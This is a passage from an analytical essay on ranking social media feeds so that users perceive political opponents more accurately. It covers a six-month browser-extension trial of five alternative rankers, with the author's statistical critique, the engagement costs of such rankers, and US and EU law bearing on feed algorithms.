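- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, a quarter of them left-leaning, half moderate and a quarter right-leaning. It matched the stories to subjects the user had already been seeing, and its additions made up at most 15% of a day's posts.

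Of these, the second ranker is also somewhat relevant to accurate perception, because it penalises posts that make claims about a whole group. It should rank a post like "Republicans all hate teachers" lower. But Perspective's definition of stereotyping also covers claims about an unspecified part of a group, so "many Republicans oppose this bill" could be penalised even if it is true.

As in the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, a browser extension altered each batch of posts before participants saw it. The control group's posts also passed through the researchers' server but came back unchanged. Everyone waited the same half-second, so slower loading couldn't cause differences in behavior between the groups.

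Recruitment involved more than a dozen market research firms and cost over $400,000. About 255,000 people started the screening survey, and 17,095 installed the extension. The final sample was the 9,386 people who kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. About 62% of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the rankers or to the control group.

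The trial ran for about six months, but the surveys covered less time. The two rankers based on Perspective started on 6 September 2024. The other three started a month later on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. The second survey took place in the week before the November election, and the last from 10 to 20 January 2025, before the inauguration. By the second survey, participants with the Challenging Stereotypes ranker had used it for only three to four weeks on X and Reddit, and one to two weeks on Facebook. By the last survey, they had used it for about three months on all three platforms.

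Stray and colleagues estimated each ranker's effect by comparing how its group's answers changed over time with how the control group's answers changed. If the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties grew by 2 degrees in the control group but by only 0.5 degrees in a ranker's group, the estimated effect would be −1.5 degrees. This method removes lasting differences between the groups and changes that affected everyone, such as the election.

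### Small changes in feelings

The table gives the survey results in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error is how far an estimate typically strays from the true effect by chance. An asterisk marks an effect with p below 0.05, meaning that a result at least this far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time if the ranker had no effect.

| Ranker | Affective polarization | Perceived support for violence | Empathy | Trust in people |
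|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | −0.027 (0.012)* | +0.018 (0.027) | +0.012 (0.028) | +0.062 (0.029)* |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (0.017)* | −0.017 (0.040) | +0.032 (0.041) | +0.097 (0.041)* |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (0.019) | +0.011 (0.040) | −0.004 (0.043) | +0.025 (0.042) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (0.019) | +0.072 (0.037) | +0.027 (0.039) | +0.041 (0.041) |
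| Add News | −0.044 (0.017)* | +0.024 (0.041) | −0.049 (0.039) | +0.068 (0.042) |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (0.018) | −0.004 (0.040) | +0.058 (0.042) | +0.078 (0.043) |

The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with a question about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. It fell by 0.027 SD across all five rankers. General trust in other people rose by about 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Empathy, measured by how hard and how important people found it to see things from the other party's point of view, didn't change significantly. Neither did participants' own support for violence or their news knowledge, even among those with Add News.

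The gap between the two parties on the thermometer alone shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of growth in American polarization. The result for the combined index was statistically significant, but the thermometer result was not (p < 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3 degrees to no change).

The gap can also shrink just because people cool toward their own party. Participants felt slightly better about the other party (+0.025 SD) and slightly worse about their own (−0.028 SD), though neither change was significant on its own. The comparison in the trial's paper between its 1.5 degrees and the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X is therefore misleading. The X figure covers only warmth toward the other party, while roughly half of the change in this trial seems to come from people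 cooling toward their own.

Before the trial, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables* said the team would correct the main outcomes for the number of tests, because testing more outcomes raises the chance of finding an effect by luck. The published results include no such correction. The pooled effect on polarization has a p-value of about 0.02. Multiplying it by eight, the number of survey outcomes in the results, is the simplest and strictest correction and would give about 0.2.

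Polarization fell with every ranker, which encourages Stafford. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford takes this to suggest that the platforms' algorithms are polarizing by default and that most alternatives would be better. The consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five groups were compared with the same control group. If the control group became a little more polarized by chance, all five rankers would appear to reduce polarization. Three of the five effects were also well within the range of chance.

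The results also don't show which ranker works best. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that the trial was too small to tell the rankers apart. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, a review of the evidence for promoting civil posts, calls that evidence "a single null result" and suggests that promoting them may not be enough unless a platform also demotes hostile ones. This is plausible, since the estimated effect was −0.015 SD without the penalties for hostility and −0.042 SD with them, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the penalties may have made no difference.

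### The effect on perceived support for violence

Participants predicted how much an average supporter of the other side would approve of political violence and of threats to the leaders of the participant's own party. This is the outcome most relevant to accurate perception.

Together, the five rankers had no significant effect on these predictions. The estimate was slightly positive, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.07 SD, so the rankers probably did not reduce perceived support for violence by more than about 0.04 SD on average.

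Challenging Stereotypes had the largest effect of the five rankers, +0.072 SD, with p just above 0.05. Stray and colleagues don't say whether a positive effect means that participants thought their opponents more supportive of violence or less. It probably means more, because the answers ran from 0 for "not at all justified" or "never OK" to 100 for "extremely justified" or "always OK", and Beknazar-Yuzbashev's registration doesn't mention reversing them. Some doubt remains because the researchers evidently did reverse the trust scale, on which 100 stands for "you can't be too careful", since they report a positive effect there as a rise in trust.

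If the sign is as it seems, the ranker meant to correct people's views of their opponents made those views slightly more negative. The change would be about 2 points out of 100 if the answers varied about as much as those on trust. It could easily be due to luck, since with five rankers there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one will reach p below 0.1 on a given outcome even if none has any effect. Still, the confidence interval for this ranker runs from about zero to +0.15 SD, so it probably produced little or none of the improvement its designers hoped for on this measure.

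Such an effect could arise in several ways. The inserted posts often came from news outlets, and a news story about a politician who disagrees with their party may also describe how angrily the rest of the party reacted. Participants who had few political posts in their feeds would also have seen more politics in the middle of a bitter election. Researchers could check both explanations by examining the posts people saw, but Stray and colleagues have not yet analysed the text.

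The effect may also differ by party. Across all five rankers, perceived support for violence rose by 0.062 SD among participants who weren't Democrats and fell by 0.011 SD among Democrats. The difference was statistically significant, but it was one of 24 such comparisons by party, race and sex. That makes it too weak to rely on, but it is a reason to look at each party separately in future trials.

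### Why the trial can't settle the question of accuracy

A rise in perceived support for violence probably makes people less accurate, because both parties tend to overestimate the other's support, as *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* notes. But Stray and colleagues don't report how the guesses compared with the other party's real answers, so participants may have been underestimating it before the rise.

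They could still make that comparison using participants' answers about their own support for violence. They would have to weight those answers, because people who install a research extension on a desktop computer are not typical voters. They would also need to check the wording, because the paper gives two versions of the question on justified violence, one about violence by the participant's own party and one about violence by the other party.

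Challenging Stereotypes also dealt mainly with subjects other than violence. A post in which a Democrat rejects reparations may teach a Republican that Democrats disagree about reparations, but it has no obvious bearing on whether Democrats condone threats. In the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, corrections tended to change only attitudes related to their content. The trial's main outcomes didn't include where participants thought the other party stood on any issue, how much they thought its members disagreed with one another, or what they thought their own side would say about talking to opponents. The ranker could have made all of these beliefs more or less accurate without affecting the results.

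Measuring them would have taken only a few more questions. Participants had already given their own positions on the nine subjects that the ranker used to match posts to users. The researchers could also have asked them to guess the average position of the other party's supporters on those subjects, then compared the guesses with the real answers of participants from that party. Before the trial, the team had offered to consider up to three extra survey questions from each competing group.

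### How small an effect it could detect

The trial could also have missed effects on perception because its estimates were imprecise. With a standard error of 0.04, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.11 SD, or 2.8 times the standard error. That is more than twice the typical effect of ranking changes on broad attitudes. Even with all five rankers combined, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was about 0.08 SD.

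The estimates for polarization were about twice as precise as those for perceived support for violence, even though both came from the same people. This is probably because people's feelings toward the parties are fairly stable, while their guesses about what a stranger would condone vary a lot from one survey to the next. To match that precision for perceived support for violence, the trial would have needed about five times as many participants. A trial designed to measure accuracy would need more participants than one designed to measure warmth, or more questions about each belief so that the random errors average out.

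The trial was smaller than planned. The team had hoped for up to 12,000 responses to the last survey and received 3,739, or about 500 for each ranker and 1,100 for the control group if dropout rates were equal. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, so the losses probably didn't bias the comparison, but they did make it less precise.

Each week the extension showed one short question in the feed, meant to detect more immediate effects. Two of the questions were about violence by the other party. None of the reported answers changed significantly, and each question received only about 1,600 to 2,700 answers over the whole trial.

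Participants also had little exposure to the new rankers. The extension worked only on computers, so the platforms' usual rankers still determined everything people saw on their phones. Someone who split their time evenly between the two would have seen stereotype-breaking posts in about a tenth of their overall feed rather than a fifth. Many people also spent very little time on the platforms on their computers. In the two weeks or more before the new rankers started, the median participant with recorded Facebook use had it open there for about 2.6 minutes a day, and the medians for Reddit and X were under a minute.

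The Prosocial Ranking Challenge expects larger effects if a platform adopts one of these rankers, partly because the platform could also reach people's phones. It also expects less polarized users to share less polarizing posts, and journalists and politicians to adapt to what the new ranker rewards. With Challenging Stereotypes, that adaptation could help or hurt. More politicians might admit to views that their party dislikes, which would give voters a truer picture of them. But a ranker that rewards surprise also rewards people who pretend to belong to a party to criticise it, and it would be hard to tell them from sincere dissenters with a language model.

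The team also argues that changing the algorithm has lasting and possibly growing effects, unlike a single video or quiz. The trial doesn't establish this, because the analysis averages the effect across the surveys before the election and in January. Comparing the two would show whether the effect grew or faded, though even less precisely.

The researchers recorded 196 million posts and comments that appeared in participants' feeds, along with 84 million likes, shares and other actions, and they plan to release an anonymised version of the data. Other researchers could combine it with a poll of voters from the same period to work out how far each participant's feed misrepresented the other party before and after the rankers started. This would show whether Challenging Stereotypes brought feeds closer to the real range of opinion or overshot it, even though nobody asked participants what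 they thought that range was.

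## What users and platforms would give up

A feed that gives people a more accurate picture of their opponents may be less enjoyable to read, and the platform may earn less. The argument's fifth premise is that these losses are acceptable. Their size depends on how good the existing rankers are, how long users have had to adjust and whether rival platforms make the same change.

### When a better feed costs nothing

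A platform can use the constraint described earlier, a limit on perception error, to choose between whole rankers:

Choose the ranker r with the highest E(r) for which P(r) ≤ L

E(r) is the engagement that ranker r produces, P(r) is the average perception error of its users, and L is the largest error the platform will accept. In this made-up example, a platform has five rankers to choose from:

| Ranker | Minutes of use per day | Average perception error |
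|---|---|---|
| Current | 30 | 25 points |
| A | 31 | 22 points |
| B | 30.5 | 18 points |
| C | 29 | 14 points |
| D | 24 | 10 points |

With a limit of 20 points, the platform should choose B, which has a lower error and more minutes of use than its current ranker. With a limit of 15 points, it should choose C, which reduces use by one minute compared with the current ranker, and with a limit of 10, it should choose D, which reduces use by six. Each step from A to D lowers the error by four points, but the loss of use grows from half a minute at the first step to a minute and a half at the second and five minutes at the third.

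Rankers A to D lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving one measure means worsening another. The current ranker doesn't, so the platform can improve both engagement and the accuracy of users' perceptions. But a company that discovers this may switch to A and keep the extra minute. Choosing B would then mean giving up half a minute, so the platform can improve accuracy without losing engagement only if it hasn't already found its most engaging ranker.

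Platforms may well not have found the ranking weights that keep users coming back. Cunningham and colleagues report that a ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms, and that finding these weights is a hard statistical problem. Experiments have to be so large and long that a company can try only a few combinations, while estimates from past data mix the effect of a weight with differences between users.

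*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) gives another reason to expect that feeds could be improved. It models a platform where most users like popular content and a minority like niche content. Ranking by predicted engagement can serve users badly, but a policy that starts with a mix of both kinds is close to the best possible for both engagement and users. Because a feed has many slots, the platform can use a few to try something unusual without losing much. The model doesn't include beliefs about other people, but the same reasoning could apply to a few posts chosen to make those beliefs more accurate.

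### Time spent in the six-month trial

Stray and colleagues see their trial as evidence that platforms can do better on both counts. They report that their five rankers together reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Relative to average use, that is a fall of about 7% on Facebook, a fall of 11% on Reddit and a rise of 11% on X. Total time across the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes, or 2%, with p below 0.1. (This is less than the three separate changes add up to, perhaps because a minute in which someone used two platforms counts only once in the total.)

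The results for the individual rankers don't fit these headline figures. The table shows the changes in minutes a day, and asterisks mark p-values below 0.05.

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.06 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | +0.06 |
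| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.30* |
| Simple average of the five | −0.29 | +0.13 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Published figure for all five | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* | −0.19 |
| Published figure for the first two | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* | −0.19 |

The published figures for all five rankers are nearly identical to those for the two that use Perspective scores. Of the eight estimates, four for time and four for likes, shares and other actions, only one differs, by 0.001 minutes on Facebook. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since Diverse Approval had the opposite effect on X.

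The statistical model probably explains the match. On each date, it compares people who enrolled on the same day and started treatment the same number of days ago. Stray and colleagues gave most of the control group a notional start in early September, when the two Perspective rankers began. The other three rankers started later, so on any given date almost nobody in the control group had started the same number of days ago as their users. Those users would therefore have almost no influence on the estimate.

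The survey results come from a simpler model and don't show this problem. But the headline figures for time are best read as results for the two Perspective rankers, and the average increase on X across all five rankers was probably closer to 0.13 minutes. No corrected version seems to have appeared, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge repeats the original figures in its summary.

Even the corrected reading deserves caution, because a few heavy users can change these averages a lot. Before the trial, mean use of X was almost six minutes a day, but the median was under a minute. If just seven of the 2,712 people assigned to the two Perspective rankers each spent two more hours a day on X, they would account for nearly the whole increase. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the increase disappeared and total time fell by 0.43 minutes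 a day.

The results may also be less certain than the asterisks suggest. To increase statistical power, the researchers used a method that relies on the trial's many days, but it may understate how much the results would change with different participants. This might help explain why the effects were opposite on different platforms, which the team says it can't account for.

Users of Challenging Stereotypes, the ranking most relevant to accurate perception, spent about the same total time and took 0.64 more actions a day, such as liking and sharing, an increase of about 11%. So a feed can include many posts that break political stereotypes without driving people away, at least on a desktop computer for a few months. Diverse Approval reduced actions by about 9%.

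### Why users may like an accurate feed less

Participants reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankers. The surveys asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful there, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 SD across all five rankers (p < 0.01). It fell by 0.064 SD with Challenging Stereotypes and 0.068 SD with Add News. The other three rankers had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant.

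These changes are small. A fall of 0.064 SD would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people down two or three places. General well-being didn't change measurably. Still, people who had the Challenging Stereotypes ranker reacted to more posts but described a worse experience, and a company that looked only at engagement would have counted the ranker as a success.

Stray and colleagues suggest several reasons. Bad news can lower people's mood, and reading things that contradict their beliefs can be unpleasant. Both rankers also inserted posts from accounts that people didn't follow, which may have crowded out posts they wanted. This last reason seems incomplete, because Diverse Approval also inserted such posts and the index fell by only 0.010 SD. Its posts were meant to appeal to both parties, which may explain the difference. The team also admits that it never tested the rankers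 on users beforehand, so better versions might avoid some of the decline.

Some of the loss to users may be unavoidable, however. An accurate feed has to show opponents' real hostility, but it also has to remove some of the posts that make them look ridiculous, and users may miss those posts. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences kept about as many attacks on opponents as Twitter's did. But participants in the Bluesky experiment enjoyed the diversified feed more than the engagement feed after the election, so a less heated feed can also be more pleasant.

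A lower score on this index also may not always mean that users are worse off. A user may be upset by a story about the other party and still be glad she read it. Stray and colleagues report only the combined index, so the fall could come from more upsetting posts, fewer meaningful connections or both. Many people would probably accept a loss of this size in return for a more accurate picture of their opponents. But Challenging Stereotypes didn't improve the one belief about opponents that the trial measured, so there is no demonstrated benefit to offset the loss.

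### What happens when hostile posts disappear

Hostile posts are overrepresented in many feeds, so an accurate ranker would usually show fewer of them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested how this affects engagement. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For half of them, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, removing about 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would have seen.

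An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and people saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. At the advertising prices of the time, Facebook's loss comes to about 65 cents per person over the six weeks. That would add up to a large sum across its three billion users, even though most of them bring in less revenue than Americans do.

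People don't necessarily enjoy the posts that hold their attention. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing extra for doing so. Yet there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than neutral ones, though they didn't ask for more to read posts that only contained swearing.

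Two much larger trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor found no such loss. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes the second, in which the platform hid offensive posts and comments from 50,000 users and left the feeds of another 50,000 unchanged. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but visits, posts read, posts written and advertisements viewed didn't change significantly over 60 days.

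Grüning and Katsaros conclude that filtering may be low-risk, and that the weak filter in their first trial, which cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, can't explain the lack of an effect. But only about one in 1,700 posts viewed in the control group was offensive enough to be filtered, so the 95% cut left the feed almost unchanged. The browser extension used a much lower threshold and removed about one item in 14. The Nextdoor result is also consistent with a commercial loss. Advertisements viewed fell by an estimated 5% or so, with a 95% confidence interval from an 11% fall to a 1.5% rise.

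More seriously, users' mental health may suffer. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 664 people in which a browser extension hid toxic posts from some of them on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression in that group rose by 0.15 SD compared with the control group, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect.

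The most likely reason is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side, so people may have lost touch with what their friends and allies were arguing about. This is a problem for accuracy ranking, because its designers would have good reason to demote attacks on the out-group from the user's own side. But they may not need to hide those posts. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic only moved hostile posts down, and participants' well-being stayed the same, though that trial used different questions. The mental health finding also needs to be replicated in a larger sample before anyone designs a feed around it.

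### Short-term use and long-term loyalty

Most of these experiments measured how much people used a platform over weeks or months. Companies care more about retention, or whether users keep coming back, and a change can affect usage and retention differently.

Dropping engagement ranking altogether seems to reduce how much people use a platform. Cunningham and colleagues report that a roughly chronological feed cut time on Facebook by 3% after ten days in one test, and use was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiment, time spent fell by an average of 20% over three months. A group of Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) found that replacing personalized posts with random ones on an Indian platform cut time spent by 35% in a month, a larger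 drop than in the ten-day Facebook test.

Platforms have had better results when they added other goals to engagement. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait, from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users viewed about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

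A company that judged either change by its first few weeks would have made the wrong decision. Stray and colleagues claim that six months was probably long enough to capture lasting effects, citing industry experience that users adjust in about three months. YouTube's result fits that estimate, but Facebook's casts some doubt on the claim because it shows that activity can look better after a month and worse after two years.

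Neither case shows that ranking for accuracy would have the same benefit. People who click on trashy videos often notice that they have wasted their time, and may then visit less. Someone who is wrong about what Republicans believe doesn't know it, so she has no reason to appreciate a feed that corrects her, and may even decide that it has become biased. Cunningham and colleagues found little public evidence on steering feeds toward long-term outcomes such as lower polarization, and accuracy about opponents would be an even newer goal.

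### One platform or all of them

A platform that changes alone may lose users to its rivals. People whose browser extension hid toxic posts spent 22% more time, or 1.8 more minutes a day, on 38 related websites where the extension didn't work. Most of the extra time went to other social media such as Reddit.

Suppose that two platforms each have 30 minutes of a user's day. A platform that adopts an accurate ranker loses three minutes, two of which go to the other platform. (The numbers are made up.)

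| | Minutes on platform 1 | Minutes on platform 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither changes | 30 | 30 |
| Only platform 1 changes | 27 | 32 |
| Both change | 29 | 29 |

If both platforms change their rankers, each loses only one minute of use. But each gets more use by keeping its old ranker, whether its rival also keeps its own (30 minutes instead of 27) or changes (32 instead of 29). Both may therefore refuse to change, even though they could easily absorb the loss if they changed together. An experiment on one platform would measure the three-minute loss and overstate the loss from an industry-wide rule. The six-month trial came closer to testing such a rule because it changed three platforms at once, but participants could still turn to TikTok or to the same platforms on their phones.

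Advertisers could make up for some of the loss by paying more to appear in a calmer feed, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt they would pay much more. After Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers worried about what their ads would appear next to. The price of a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024.

People who have worked at and studied large platforms argue in Lawfare that companies don't optimize for engagement alone, since they need a healthy platform to survive. The histories of YouTube and Facebook partly support this. A company acting in its own long-term interest will demote clickbait because clickbait eventually drives users away, but it has no similar reason to correct beliefs about political opponents unless users, advertisers or regulators reward it for doing so.

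### Making the trade-off public

Outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff is acceptable if only the companies know what would be lost. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms disclose how they measure long-term user value, what data and weights their ranking systems use, and which metrics they use to evaluate the teams that design those systems. Platforms would also have to keep some users on an older design for at least 12 months at a time, publish the combined results, and let an independent auditor check them.

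The disclosure about teams matters because, according to the version for US policymakers, companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, and investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's figures has little reason to wait three months for viewing time to recover. The institute's global version would have platforms optimize every user's feed for long-term value by default, while the US version would require this only for minors and let adults choose a ranker.

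Long-term value to the user doesn't necessarily include accurate beliefs about other people, so a platform could meet all these requirements with satisfaction surveys alone. But the year-long comparisons would be a good place to add questions about the out-group. If a platform published the change in perception error next to the changes in retention and revenue, outsiders could see how much retention and revenue it would give up for each point of accuracy.

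A smaller test may come sooner. Members of the trial's team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related apps use and create feeds of this kind. Users there can switch feeds at any time and aren't paid to stay, so their choices should show whether people will accept a less flattering and more accurate feed. However, those who try it will be volunteers, who may tolerate such a feed better than most people would.

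## Free expression and who may set the goal

A platform could choose to rank its feed for accurate perception of opposing groups, a government could require it, or users could select it for themselves. The same objections arise in each case, but their strength depends on who makes the decision. For example, an activist whose posts are shown less often has a much stronger complaint if a government required the change than if her readers chose it.

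### A platform acting on its own

An accuracy ranker reduces the audience of people who have broken no rule. In the earlier example of a party with five hardliners, counting each author once would cut each hardliner's share of the party's posts in the feed from 12% to about 2%.

Every ranking demotes someone, which is the usual reply, but the reason for the demotion matters too. Engagement ranking demotes a post when the particular reader seems unlikely to respond to it. Accuracy ranking is harder to justify to the author, because it may demote a post for expressing a view that few others in the author's party share, even if the reader would have enjoyed it.

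A platform could meet much of this objection by applying the goal only to posts it recommends from accounts the user doesn't follow, since nobody has a right to a stranger's attention. However, the results of Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow matter a great deal, so this could leave a good part of the error in users' perceptions in place.

A platform that ranks for accuracy also has to decide what Republicans or Democrats really believe, and many people would say that no company should certify that. Defenders can answer that polls are public, so anyone can criticise the wording or pay for a rival poll, and that elections regularly expose pollsters who get things wrong. But elections only test forecasts of votes, not estimates of attitudes such as how many Republicans respect Democrats.

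A platform could claim less authority by treating the truth as a range. Suppose three reputable polls put a party's support for a law at 22%, 28% and 35%, while only 5% of the party's posts in the feed support it. The ranker would raise that share to 22% and no further, because going higher would mean choosing between pollsters. If the share were already 30%, the ranker would change nothing. Someone would still have to decide which polls are reputable, but a published list of polls is easier to dispute than a formula with hundreds of terms.

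### Whether steering beliefs is manipulation

Changing what people believe about each other without asking them looks like manipulation. Engagement ranking also shapes beliefs, as defenders often reply, but that careless influence doesn't entitle anyone to change people's beliefs deliberately.

On a common philosophical account, an influence is manipulative when it gets around a person's judgement, usually by staying hidden. A fair sample of what opponents say instead gives the reader better evidence to judge by. One test of a design is whether it would still work if users knew about it. A feed that shows opinions in the proportions that polls find would pass, and a label explaining this would probably help readers interpret what they see.

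Designs that misrepresent a group on purpose do worse on this test. A designer might underrepresent hardliners to offset readers' habit of giving angry posts extra weight. If readers learned from a label that the feed leaves out some angry Republicans, they might mentally add them back, and the correction would fail. A feed full of posts that break stereotypes has the same problem if it works only while readers think those posts are typical.

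Stray and colleagues describe such rankers as attempts to create "impartial mediators" between groups. A mediator normally has the agreement of both sides. The participants in their trial consented to take part, though they didn't know which ranker they had. A platform that changed its default feed would not have even that consent, so it should at least announce the goal and let people leave.

### When a neutral rule hits one party harder

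A rule that never mentions party can still disadvantage one party more than the other. In a made-up example, every member of two parties posts, and the platform starts counting each author once.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardliners among members | 10% | 10% |
| Hardliners' share of posts before | 50% | 20% |
| Hardliners' share of posts after | 10% | 10% |
| Exposure that hardliners lose | 80% | 50% |

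The last row shows a larger correction for Party A's hardliners because the feed had exaggerated their numbers by 40 percentage points and those of Party B's hardliners by only 10. Party A's hardliners could still cite the difference as proof of bias. The rule would be biased if it left the feed less accurate about one party than the other. For example, a language model might misclassify Party A's slang as abuse and push its hardliners down to 3%. An accuracy goal at least makes this kind of bias measurable, because the feed can be compared with polls, while a toxicity score has no such benchmark.

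This argument may not persuade people who already distrust the company. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranker led users to follow more conservative activists, so limiting activists' reach there would probably have hurt conservatives more, while on Bluesky it would hurt the left more. Either side could then ask lawmakers to step in, as conservatives in Texas did in 2021, when the main sponsor of a state law accused the "West Coast oligarchs" who ran social media companies of silencing them.

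### What American law allows

The Texas law barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida passed a similar one. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) sent the cases on both laws back to lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. But five justices explained how the First Amendment, which protects free speech from government interference, applies to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube.

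They reasoned that a platform is expressing itself when it applies its own content standards to select and order other people's posts, much as a newspaper does when it edits an opinion page or parade organisers do when they decide who may march. A state can't override such choices to "improve or better balance the speech market", however unfair the existing balance may be.

A platform that chooses accuracy as its goal is therefore in a strong legal position, but a law requiring that goal would very probably fail. Texas lost the argument even under the more lenient of the usual tests, which requires a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing expression. A state might not avoid this problem by writing a rule that ignores what posts say, such as a limit on how many posts by one author a feed may show. If lawmakers wanted the limit to correct the mix of opinions, their purpose would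 be the same as Texas's. The Court also repeated an older principle that government may not restrict some speakers "in order to enhance the relative voice of others", and equal weighting of authors does something very close to that.

A state could argue that it wants voters to hold true beliefs, which is different from wanting balance. But a rule about how typical a post is depends on what the post says, and courts usually apply their most demanding test to such rules. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), a federal appeals court applied that test to a California rule that stopped platforms from showing minors like counts on posts. The court found the rule probably unconstitutional because the state could have protected children in less restrictive ways, such as by encouraging voluntary filters. A law on how feeds portray political parties would be more intrusive than a law on like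 counts, and a state could pursue the same aim by publishing polls itself.

### What the Supreme Court left open

The majority in *Moody* said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, "without any regard to independent content standards". In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines what counts as hateful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* counts four of the nine justices as raising this doubt.

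Lower courts have since differed on when a feed algorithm counts as protected expression. Nelson treated an algorithm as more likely to be expression the more it carries out human editorial directions. In Florida, Judge Robert Hinkle interpreted the Constitution's protection broadly. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) quotes his finding that the editorial judgments of six platforms "at least influence the content of their feeds", which he considered enough for protection even if users' viewing habits determine much of the order. He still declined to decide the case without a trial.

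Litigation over California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act produced a narrower reading of free expression protections. The Act bars platforms from giving minors personalised feeds unless a parent agrees. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect all its feeds, and Google and TikTok brought similar challenges. In August 2026, a federal judge refused to block the personalised feed rules (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

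MLex's *Meta, TikTok, Google denied injunction against Calif. social-media addiction law* (2026) reports that Judge Davila found the companies had not shown that their feeds "convey an expressive message or reflect human editorial judgment". According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), Davila accepted that a decision to ban posts about self-harm expresses a value. But he reasoned that a platform shows someone cat videos because it predicts that they will watch, not because it wants to express a favorable view of cats. He called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

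EPIC's *NetChoice v. Wilson* (2026), a privacy group's brief in another case, draws much the same distinction between moderating content and profiling users for revenue. On the other side, Calvert's *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026) calls the ruling a blow to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content they seem to enjoy. Later in August, Davila also refused to suspend the rules during the appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September, the companies urged an appeals court to block enforcement (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

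X's published formula is poorly described as a mirror of users' behaviour, because people at X chose its weights, possibly for commercial reasons.

If Davila's reasoning survives, engagement ranking will have less protection than accuracy ranking. A company that ranks for accuracy has decided what its users ought to learn, which is much closer to what an editor does. States might then be free to restrict engagement feeds but not to say what should replace them. Protection could also depend on how the ranker makes its decisions. Challenging Stereotypes left GPT-4o to judge which posts were surprising, so Justice Barrett's question would apply to it. A ranker that followed published polls and rules written by people would have a stronger claim to protection.

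California's law could also cover an accuracy feed. Nelson explains that the restriction applies to almost any feed that uses information about a minor to choose posts, whatever the purpose. A ranker that used a 16-year-old's political leaning to decide which opponents' posts to show would need a parent's permission, though one that showed every user the same proportional mix might not.

### What European law requires

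The European Union regulates ranking more directly. Four articles of its Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, bear on an accuracy feed:

- Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count for more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch easily.
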